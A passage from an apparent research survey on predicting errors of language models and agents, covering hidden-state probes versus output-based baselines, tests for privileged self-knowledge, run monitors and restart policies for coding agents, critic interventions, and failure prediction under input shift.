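Detection was weak in these experiments too. The length-normalized probability of the answer beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the AUROC was 0.75 for the answer probability and 0.67 for the probe. The probe can be used before the model has written anything, but its AUROC was then only 0.63. The small training set may be partly responsible, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.76 on trivia with the same model and far more questions. Roy and colleagues suggest using such early warnings to decide when the model should abstain or look up information.

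Errors are easier to correct when the model can work out the right answer. Sun and colleagues used their arithmetic probe to flag suspicious steps in word problems and then asked the model to redo them. Of 200 flagged steps, 178 were wrong. The best prompts corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

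## Whether internal access reveals more than an outside observer can see

Probes can detect some errors from a model's hidden states, but the same information may be available outside the model. For example, if a probe only measures how hard a question is, a different model could make the same estimate by reading the question. Researchers call information about a model's upcoming errors "privileged knowledge" if it exists only in that model's internal states. Whether such knowledge exists matters to anyone who uses a model through a commercial service, which normally returns text but not hidden states.

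### Probes on another model's states

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested for privileged knowledge with three models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered questions from three datasets that test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two that test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, the team trained one probe on Llama's hidden state at the last token of the question. They trained other probes to predict Llama's success from the hidden states of Qwen or Gemma reading the same question. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search and comparison. They used the standard logistic regression recipe for the probes on every fifth layer and averaged AUROC over those layers for the main results.

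On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own states predicted their success no better than another model's states did. Gemma's own states had a small advantage of about 0.02 on factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so they may represent questions better in general. In mathematics, another model's states predicted success as well as the model's own did for all three models.

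### Questions on which the models disagree

Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A predictor of Qwen's success therefore also predicts Llama's most of the time, which can hide privileged knowledge. In an invented example, two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. One predictor reads B's states, always detects correctly whether B will succeed, and forecasts the same result for A. The other reads A's states and correctly predicts A's result on 80% of each kind of question.

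| Outcome | Questions | Correct forecasts about A from B's states | Correct forecasts about A from A's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Both models wrong | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Only A right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Only B right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| All questions | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both predictors are right on 80 of 100 questions, so a test on all the questions would show no privileged knowledge. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the predictor that reads A's states is right on 16 and the other on none.

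Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated their test on the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to detect whether the other model would succeed and then predict the opposite.

On these questions, a model's own states predicted its success better than outside states did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. The advantage was about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so if outside states had an AUROC of 0.50, the model's own states would have 0.525. When the team added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as another outside source, the differences in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were significant. The differences ranged from 0.030 to 0.081 when the team used each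 model's best layer instead of the average.

The percentages and differences imply that even probes of a model's own states had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on the disputed factual questions, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on all the factual questions. The probes therefore mostly detect information that the models share, such as how obscure a question is.

The disagreement test also puts outside states at a disadvantage. In the invented example, the predictor that reads B's states does worse than a coin toss on the disputed questions because its information about B is misleading there. A gap on such questions is evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but it does not measure how much a user would gain from internal access on an ordinary mix of questions. That gain was close to zero for two of the three models.

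In mathematics, a model's own states predicted its success no better than another model's states, even on questions where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, the other model's states often did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success at mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect, while success at recall depends on what a particular model has memorised. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own states was absent in the early layers, appeared about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a memory.

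### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model's hidden states might also contain more than its own outputs reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They take a question, collect correct and incorrect candidate answers, and give each candidate a score. The model's knowledge of the answer, according to that score, is

$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

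A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its token probabilities. One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
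| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe gave a higher $K$ than the best output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, with 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3 32B, the gap was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

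Since $K$ compares answers to the same question, the question's difficulty cannot raise it. But the experiment compares a model's internal states only with its own outputs. Another model might also have learned that the Volvo B58 is a bus, so knowledge hidden from a model's outputs need not be exclusive to that model. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the output scores were not.

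Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, examined how much of such a gap an observer can close without access to hidden states. They gave Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

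Most of this information was also present in the model's output. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, but it was above zero in every case, so the model always chose "yes". Changing only the threshold for answering "yes" raised accuracy to 81%. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of the logit difference by 0.076 for this model and by only 0.008 for Qwen3 8B.

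A badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking of the answers. But a model with a badly placed threshold can give useless answers while its output probabilities are still informative, so a probe should have to outperform those probabilities as well as the answers.

In the same experiment, Qwen3 0.6B always answered "yes", so it was wrong on exactly the invalid conclusions. Hidden states from Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from a different family, identified those conclusions with an AUROC of 0.990, predicting Qwen's errors better than Qwen's own hidden states did.

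### What text and past results can predict

When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using only visible features of the text predicted correctness better than a probe of the models' internal states. The classifier used ten features of each answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With correctness labels based on keywords, its AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probe. With more careful labels from two language models acting as judges, the classifier reached 0.947 on answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The result may not carry over to models whose wrong answers look complete, because these models often failed visibly, by writing fragments or half a conclusion.

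Before the model writes an answer, an outside observer can see only the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that used the question's words, length, topic and any year it mentioned. One classifier also received a label for how difficult the question was likely to be. On 784 factual questions, a probe on Qwen3 1.7B predicted correct answers 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier. Among questions about older but obscure facts, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate.

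The advantage of hidden states was much larger for another model. These are the probe's leads over the best text classifier, in percentage points of accuracy, on samples with equal numbers of successes and failures:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Llama's lead was still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed refusals, which had counted as failures and were far more common in Llama than in Qwen. This suggests that the probe detected more than coming refusals. Model size is also unlikely to explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, because the lead for Qwen3 4B on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that taught models to refuse questions they would otherwise get wrong.

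Llama's result is strong evidence that its hidden states contain more than simple features of the question. It is weaker evidence of privileged knowledge, because a classifier that counts words has very little information about the world. Another language model reading the same questions might have done as well as the probe.

Hidden states were more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. On the 784 questions, the probe led by 7.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. A model's next word, including the start of a refusal, comes directly from its last hidden state, but whether an answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model.

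Xiao and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction from the question alone. When they repeated the comparison with the answer visible, Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. An outside observer can also learn from models' past results. The team trained a Qwen3 8B model on graded answers from eight models, including Qwen3 8B itself. It predicted whether Qwen3 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on those answers. It also did slightly better on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers (0.876 against 0.853).

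The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples as each specialised one, which may explain part of its lead. Its success also doesn't rule out privileged knowledge. Xiao and colleagues tested self-prediction on all the questions, including those on which the models agreed, and this could have hidden a small difference like the one Ashuach and colleagues found. Still, training on a large record of other models' mistakes gave more accurate predictions than training on the model's own.

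A similar test of behaviour other than correctness also found no advantage from internal access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other model did.

### Baselines for a claim of self-knowledge

A high AUROC for a probe is compatible with all of these results, so a claim of self-knowledge depends on which baselines the probe outperforms. Each baseline below tests a different explanation for the probe's success.

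| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the question's words, length and topic | The probe recognises kinds of question that are usually hard |
| Token probabilities, agreement between samples and the answer's text, combined | The probe repeats what the model's outputs already reveal |
| Another model's states, or another model trained to read the same text | Any capable reader could make the same prediction |
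| Comparison within one question, or on questions where models disagree | The probe measures difficulty that all models share |

A probe of a model's internals can beat one output score without revealing more than the outputs do, as the audit of driving systems also showed. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The remaining signal could not be recovered from the outputs, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

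Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states added to a stronger baseline built from the question, the answer, token scores and agreement between samples. In one task, models had to supply the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique, and an answer was wrong if the number did not exist. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. There was little room for improvement, because the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

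On multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response. The remaining gain was clearly above zero, but the baseline did not include any other model's hidden states, so the gain could still come from information that another model would also have.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied several of these tests to a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

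The probe detected more than puzzle difficulty. Given one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 such pairs. But a separate language model, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the same 48 tokens, did about as well on the second set, both across different puzzles and between attempts at the same puzzle. Much of the information was therefore available to an outside observer in the visible text.

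## Predicting failure while an agent is working

At each step of a task, an agent writes its reasoning, takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the output, such as a test result. A run monitor uses the record of these steps to predict failure before the run ends. Most monitors use only the text, so they also work with commercial models that return nothing else. Others use token probabilities or a probe on the model's hidden states.

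After each check, the system can let the run continue, stop it, restart the task, switch to another model or call a human. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) argues that the right choice depends on why the run is failing. If the task is too hard for any available model, the system should stop or ask a human. If the model is too weak, a stronger one may succeed. Restarting with the same model helps only if the model can solve the task and this run has gone wrong.

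### Hard tasks and bad runs

A monitor can score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it cannot distinguish failing runs from successful ones on the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could do well on these runs without looking at them, by giving each run its task's failure rate as a score, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

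Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, regardless of task. The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the reverse is true, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The other 18 pairs compare runs of the same task, which have equal scores, so each pair counts as half a correct ranking. Pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.900. Within-task AUROC uses only the 18 same-task pairs, so it is 0.500.

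In general,

$$\text{pooled} = w \cdot \text{within-task} + (1-w)\cdot\text{cross-task}$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the example $w$ is 18%, but it shrinks as a benchmark grows. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied four collections of runs in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 |
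| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 |

LiveClawBench covers ten domains, and the other collections contain coding tasks. When a collection had several models, the researchers compared only runs by the same model within each task. These pairs made up less than 0.07% of all pairs, so a monitor that went from guessing to perfectly telling apart runs of the same task would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.001.

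On the SWE-agent runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. This score needs a record of past attempts at the task. For new tasks, a predictor that used the task's text and the repository's name reached only about 0.60.

Shi and Assunção found a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, with seven newer models that had attempted each task once. They predicted whether a model would fail a task from the share of 16 other models that had failed it, with an AUROC of 0.92. Monitors that read the run scored 0.62 to 0.63. Adding a monitor's score did not improve predictions based on the task's difficulty and the model's overall success rate.

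### When a run starts to look different

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a monitor on the SWE-agent runs and tested it after different numbers of turns, where a turn is one exchange between the model and its environment.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
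| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Later checkpoints exclude shorter runs, which could distort the comparison. But within-task AUROC also rose among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

On the SWE-rebench runs, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. The difference from the SWE-agent runs may come from the model, which was stronger in SWE-rebench. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures of stronger models were harder to predict. Within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

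Existing monitors did no better early on. EarlyEval, a monitor designed to predict outcomes early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent acted, but its within-task AUROC after one step was 0.49 to 0.52. Probes on hidden states from the first ten turns averaged about 0.51, although the hidden states did contain other information, such as which repository the agent was working in. For one of the two models, the experiment was large enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55, so a weaker signal could still exist.

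The choice of checkpoint can also inflate a result. Testing a monitor "25% of the way through" a run gives it indirect information about the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. One monitor's AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns that covered about the same share of the run.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 coding runs from four combinations of model and agent software, focusing on the point where a run reaches 20,000 tokens. In the largest group, 88% of the agents still working had run a test by then, and 33% had edited code. The researchers trained a small language model on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, so that recognising hard tasks could not help it. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.51). Simpler monitors based on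 counts of the agent's actions also scored about 0.50 in all four settings.

In the largest group, within-task AUROC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going. A monitor therefore has little information early in a run, when stopping it would save the most tokens. These results are not fully independent of the earlier ones, because the largest group is the same set of SWE-rebench runs and Assunção co-authored all three studies.

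People can sometimes find early warning signs that these monitors miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, before the failure, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the study included only failed runs, so it does not show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs.

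### Why restarts can lose

Srinivasan and colleagues used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. Their policies could stop a run at 20,000 tokens and restart the task from scratch, with both attempts counting toward one token limit. Under a limit of 75,000 tokens, the new attempt has 55,000 left. If it needs 50,000, it succeeds, using 70,000 tokens in total across both attempts. If it needs 60,000, it runs out, although it would have succeeded as a first attempt.

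Letting every run continue was better than restarting in 216 of the 224 tested combinations of setting, token limit, stopping threshold and restart policy. In those 216, it either solved more tasks without using more tokens or solved as many tasks with fewer tokens. Seven combinations were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the share of tasks solved by 0.003 percentage points but used more tokens.

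Half of these combinations had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left a new attempt almost no chance to finish. The larger limits are a fairer test, and under them continuing did better than restarting in 111 of 112 combinations. In one setting with a limit of 75,000 tokens, uninterrupted runs succeeded 28.7% of the time and used 68,100 tokens on average. Restarting the half of the runs with the lowest predicted chance of success lowered the success rate to 20.7% and raised average use to 69,900 tokens.

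In that setting, restarting the runs that the monitor rated lowest still beat restarting the same number at random, by 1.98 percentage points. A monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.50 can do this because it can choose better tasks to restart without choosing better runs within a task. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of an easy task and 100 of a hard one. On the easy task, 80% of runs succeed if they continue and 60% if they restart with fewer tokens. On the hard task, these rates are 10% and 4%.

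| Policy | Successes, easy task | Successes, hard task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue every run | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Restart a random half of the runs | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| Restart every run of the hard task | 80 | 4 | 84 |

The last policy beats random restarts because it interrupts runs that had little chance of success anyway. In the actual data, the choice of tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points, and the choice of runs within a task accounted for 0.24. In two of the four settings, the monitor's restarts did worse than random ones, again mainly because of which tasks it restarted.

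### When stopping a run pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of varying quality to find how good one must be for early stopping to increase the number of tasks solved within a fixed budget. With a budget of 10 million tokens for 250 tasks, the monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 after five turns, rising to about 0.93 with 5 million tokens. The early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

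This test is demanding because the system already spent its tokens first on the tasks with the most expected successes per token, so it avoided many hopeless runs without a monitor. A weaker monitor can still save money for a user who would otherwise run every task to the end.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues report such savings on SWE-bench Verified in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026). Their monitor, FailFast, has 0.6 billion parameters and reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on final outcomes, on how many of the required tests passed after each edit, and on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, when other studies also found little signal.

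With its threshold set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped 13.4% of runs, and 76% of those would have failed. These figures imply that the success rate fell from 66.6% to about 63.4%, while tokens per solved task fell by about 16%. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of tokens, compared with 20.4% for FailFast, so FailFast used more information than the length of the run. However, the results combine different tasks, so some of the savings may come from stopping work on hard ones.

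Wang and colleagues also tried to solve more tasks by restarting stopped runs. Their method gives the new attempt none of the old conversation, but lets the agent inspect the old code edits and decide whether to use them. They also chose a looser threshold, meant to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Method | Success rate | Extra tokens |
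|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 66.6% | – |
| Restart from scratch | 66.8% | 18% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 71.8% | 44% |

Keeping the edits made false alarms less harmful. Of the runs that FailFast wrongly stopped, 27.5% ended in failure after a restart from scratch, but 8.8% did when the agent could use its old edits. This fits Srinivasan and colleagues' finding that a fresh start wastes work the agent has already done. Keeping the edits also used more tokens, though, and another use of those tokens, such as a second full attempt, might have solved as many tasks.

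The cost of the monitor matters too. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's running costs that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and $r$ the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. The cost per solved task is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

which is below 1 when $g > m + r$. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, used this formula to evaluate small monitors that read the agent's last three steps. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, monitoring added about 1.5% to the cost and stopped 1% of the successful runs. Stopping avoided about 7% of the running costs, so the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%.

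When the same agent worked on a more expensive set of tasks, the monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24%, but it also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. This may suit someone with many tasks and a limited budget, but not someone who needs a particular task done. The monitor brought no savings when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the agent on SWE-bench Verified.

A more accurate monitor can still cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.75, when it judged Sonnet's runs on SWE-bench Verified. But its checks cost 45% as much as the runs themselves and saved only 16% of the running costs, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

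Prediction within a task is much easier when a developer already has labelled runs of that task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained simple classifiers on about 33 finished runs of each task and used them to judge other finished runs of the same task. The classifiers' best average within-task AUROC was about 0.95. A second method learned from many tasks how successful and failed runs differ, and then needed only a few labelled runs of a new task.

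On customer-service tasks, a version that predicts the outcome of unfinished runs stopped 45% of them early and saved 20% of the steps. Its predictions were correct 84% of the time. On medical tasks, it did little better than guessing. Such predictions suit reinforcement learning, where a model attempts the same task many times and the system can use a predicted outcome in place of a real one. But a user who gives an agent a new task usually has no labelled runs for comparison.

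### How an accurate critic can lower success

A system can warn the agent or undo its last action instead of stopping the run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches using a small language model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. On questions that require combining facts from several sources, neither intervention raised the average success rate of any of the three agents. The success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38% or lower.

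An intervention can recover a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. If $p$ is the failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of failures that it recovers and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

In one set of 100 questions, Qwen3-8B answered 58 correctly without the critic. The interventions recovered 7 of the 42 failures, or 17%, and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, or 19%. The change was therefore

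$$0.42 \times 0.167 - 0.58 \times 0.190 = -0.04,$$

or four fewer correct answers. With these rates, the interventions would help only if the agent failed more than about 53% of the time.

Part of the problem was that the critic intervened too often. It did so at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions. Only 42 of the original answers were wrong, so the agent could answer at least 36 of those 78 questions correctly on its own. In one example, the agent immediately gave the right Cantonese slang word for a Westerner, "gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the requested English spelling, and the answer counted as wrong. MiniMax often used up its allowed steps without answering, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

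Better prediction would have had a limited benefit. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that if the critic intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail, success rates would rise by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each question twice and always choosing the better answer would add 7 to 11 points, though this also assumes a perfect judge and takes more computation.

The same interventions can help an agent that usually fails. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. The interventions turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures, so the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding a warning raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this before letting a critic intervene.

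### What predicting task difficulty is good for

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much estimates of task difficulty help a system allocate computation. They gave the system 2 million tokens for 500 coding tasks. It solved 53 on average when it attempted the tasks in turn. When it chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, it solved 162, close to the 173 it could solve if it knew each task's true success rate. The estimates started from another model's results and improved as the system made its own attempts.

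This simulation gave the system each task's average token use in advance, so a real system would probably do somewhat worse. Starting with another model's results can also hurt performance. On the SWE-rebench tasks, the system solved 46 tasks when it started with those results and 53 when it started with no information about success rates.

Difficulty is less useful for choosing among similar models. Shi and Assunção trained a router to read each task's text and choose one of seven models for it. The router solved 0.4 percentage points more tasks than the best single model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Giving every failed task to a second model added 6.9 points, assuming the system could detect every failure. That gain came from the second attempt rather than from matching models to tasks.

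There were 64 tasks that all seven models failed, and they accounted for 448 of the 994 failures (45%). If a predictor could identify such tasks in advance, the system could pass them to a human without using any tokens on them.

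## How failure prediction holds up when the inputs change

Researchers usually test a failure predictor on data much like the data they fitted it on. In use, the inputs can change, for example when a camera lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or users start asking about a different subject. Both the model and its failure predictor may then do worse.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

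Jaeger and colleagues distinguish three ways the inputs to an image classifier can change. If the classifier sorts apes from bears, it might receive a corrupted image, such as a blurred photograph, a new subtype of a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape, or a new class, such as a meerkat. Only a new class is certain to cause an error, because the classifier has no correct label for it.

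Flagging unusual inputs is the same as flagging errors only when those inputs belong to new classes, for which the classifier has no correct label. Suppose a classifier makes 40 errors on 800 ordinary photographs (5%) and 60 errors on 200 photographs of unfamiliar breeds (30%). A detector that flags exactly the 200 unfamiliar photographs catches 60 errors, but it also flags 140 correct answers and misses the 40 errors on ordinary photographs. If those 200 photographs all showed new classes, the detector would catch 200 of the 240 errors with no false alarms.

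### A benchmark for image classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare confidence scores under all of these conditions. It uses six sets of images: wildlife photographs, tumour tissue, house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a selection of ImageNet photographs. To create new subtypes, they used existing splits of three of these sets and left some classes out of broader categories in CIFAR-100. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to the CIFAR images. For new classes, they used images from other datasets or from classes they had withheld from training.

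The scores came from research fields that rarely compare their methods. They included the maximum softmax probability, entropy, the maximum logit, several dropout scores and three methods that train a confidence score, including ConfidNet. For a vision transformer network pretrained on ImageNet, the researchers also tested a distance score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. They ranked the scores by AURC, the average error rate among answered cases over all levels of coverage.

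The plain softmax score did best overall. Either alone or averaged over dropout runs, it was the best score or close to it on nearly all the ordinary test sets and shifts, except for new classes. The results for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 show the pattern:

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
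| Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New subtypes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

*AURC in percent; lower is better. Values are comparable within a row. They are high for new classes because every such image counts as an error.*

The distance score helped with some new classes but did worse on the other shifts. Trained scores were also unreliable outside the datasets their developers had proposed them for. On wildlife photographs from new locations, ConfidNet did worse than the softmax score from the same type of network, with an AURC of 14.4% compared with 7.0%. On tumour tissue, however, ConfidNet did better than softmax both before and after the shift.

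For the vision transformer on tumour tissue, averaging over dropout runs slightly improved the AURC on familiar images but worsened it from 6.3% to 30.4% after the shift. AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so dropout may have produced more errors as well as a worse ranking.

Mutual information, which measures disagreement between dropout runs, should in theory work best on new classes, where the model lacks knowledge. Jaeger and colleagues did not find this advantage on shifted images. They also found that rounding at ordinary numerical precision can make the softmax score less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's largest probabilities often rounded to exactly 1, so those predictions could no longer be ranked by confidence. AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits.

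A later study by Liang and colleagues found that another simple score, the gap between the two largest logits, can do much better than the softmax score. They tested an accurate ImageNet classifier on a mixture of ordinary, corrupted and new-class photographs. Averaged over coverage levels up to 10%, the selective risk was 5.2% with the softmax score and 0.3% with the logit gap. Over all coverage levels, the difference was smaller, 6.6% against 5.4%. Four scores designed to detect unusual inputs did worse than softmax overall, at 7.2% to 11.8%. On wildlife photographs and product reviews, the softmax score and the logit gap performed about equally well. Softmax may still be a good default, but developers can compute both scores from the same outputs and compare them on their own data.

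In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati tested only clean CIFAR-10 photographs and no shifted images, so the experiment is evidence about how well a distance score works when the inputs have not changed. The 5,000 images rated safest included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 48 when ranked by distance. A distance score would have to make up for this disadvantage by catching more errors on shifted images.

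### When a guaranteed error rate stops holding

A guarantee on the error rate can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if the classifier is just as accurate on each kind of case. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases are easy, with a 2% chance of error, and 10% are hard, with a 20% chance. A system that answers all of them has an error rate of 3.8%, which meets a limit of 5%. If the share of hard cases later rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 9.2%.

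If the developer can tell easy and hard cases apart, reweighting corrects the estimate without new labels. The developer counts how common each kind of case has become and gives each calibration case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Easy cases get a weight of 60/90, or 2/3, and hard cases get 40/10, or 4. In a calibration set of 1,000 cases, one would expect 18 errors among the 900 easy cases and 20 among the 100 hard ones. The weighted number of errors is then 18 × 2/3 + 20 × 4 = 92, out of a total weight of 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 9.2%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the general rule:

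$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\cdot\text{loss}\,]$$

It holds under covariate shift, where only the mix of known kinds of input changes.

The developer can then make the system abstain more often. If it answers all the easy cases and 12 of every 40 hard ones, its error rate is exactly 5% and its coverage is 72%. Reweighting can therefore restore the limit on errors, but only with lower coverage than before. At 80% coverage, the lowest possible error rate in this example is 6.5%.

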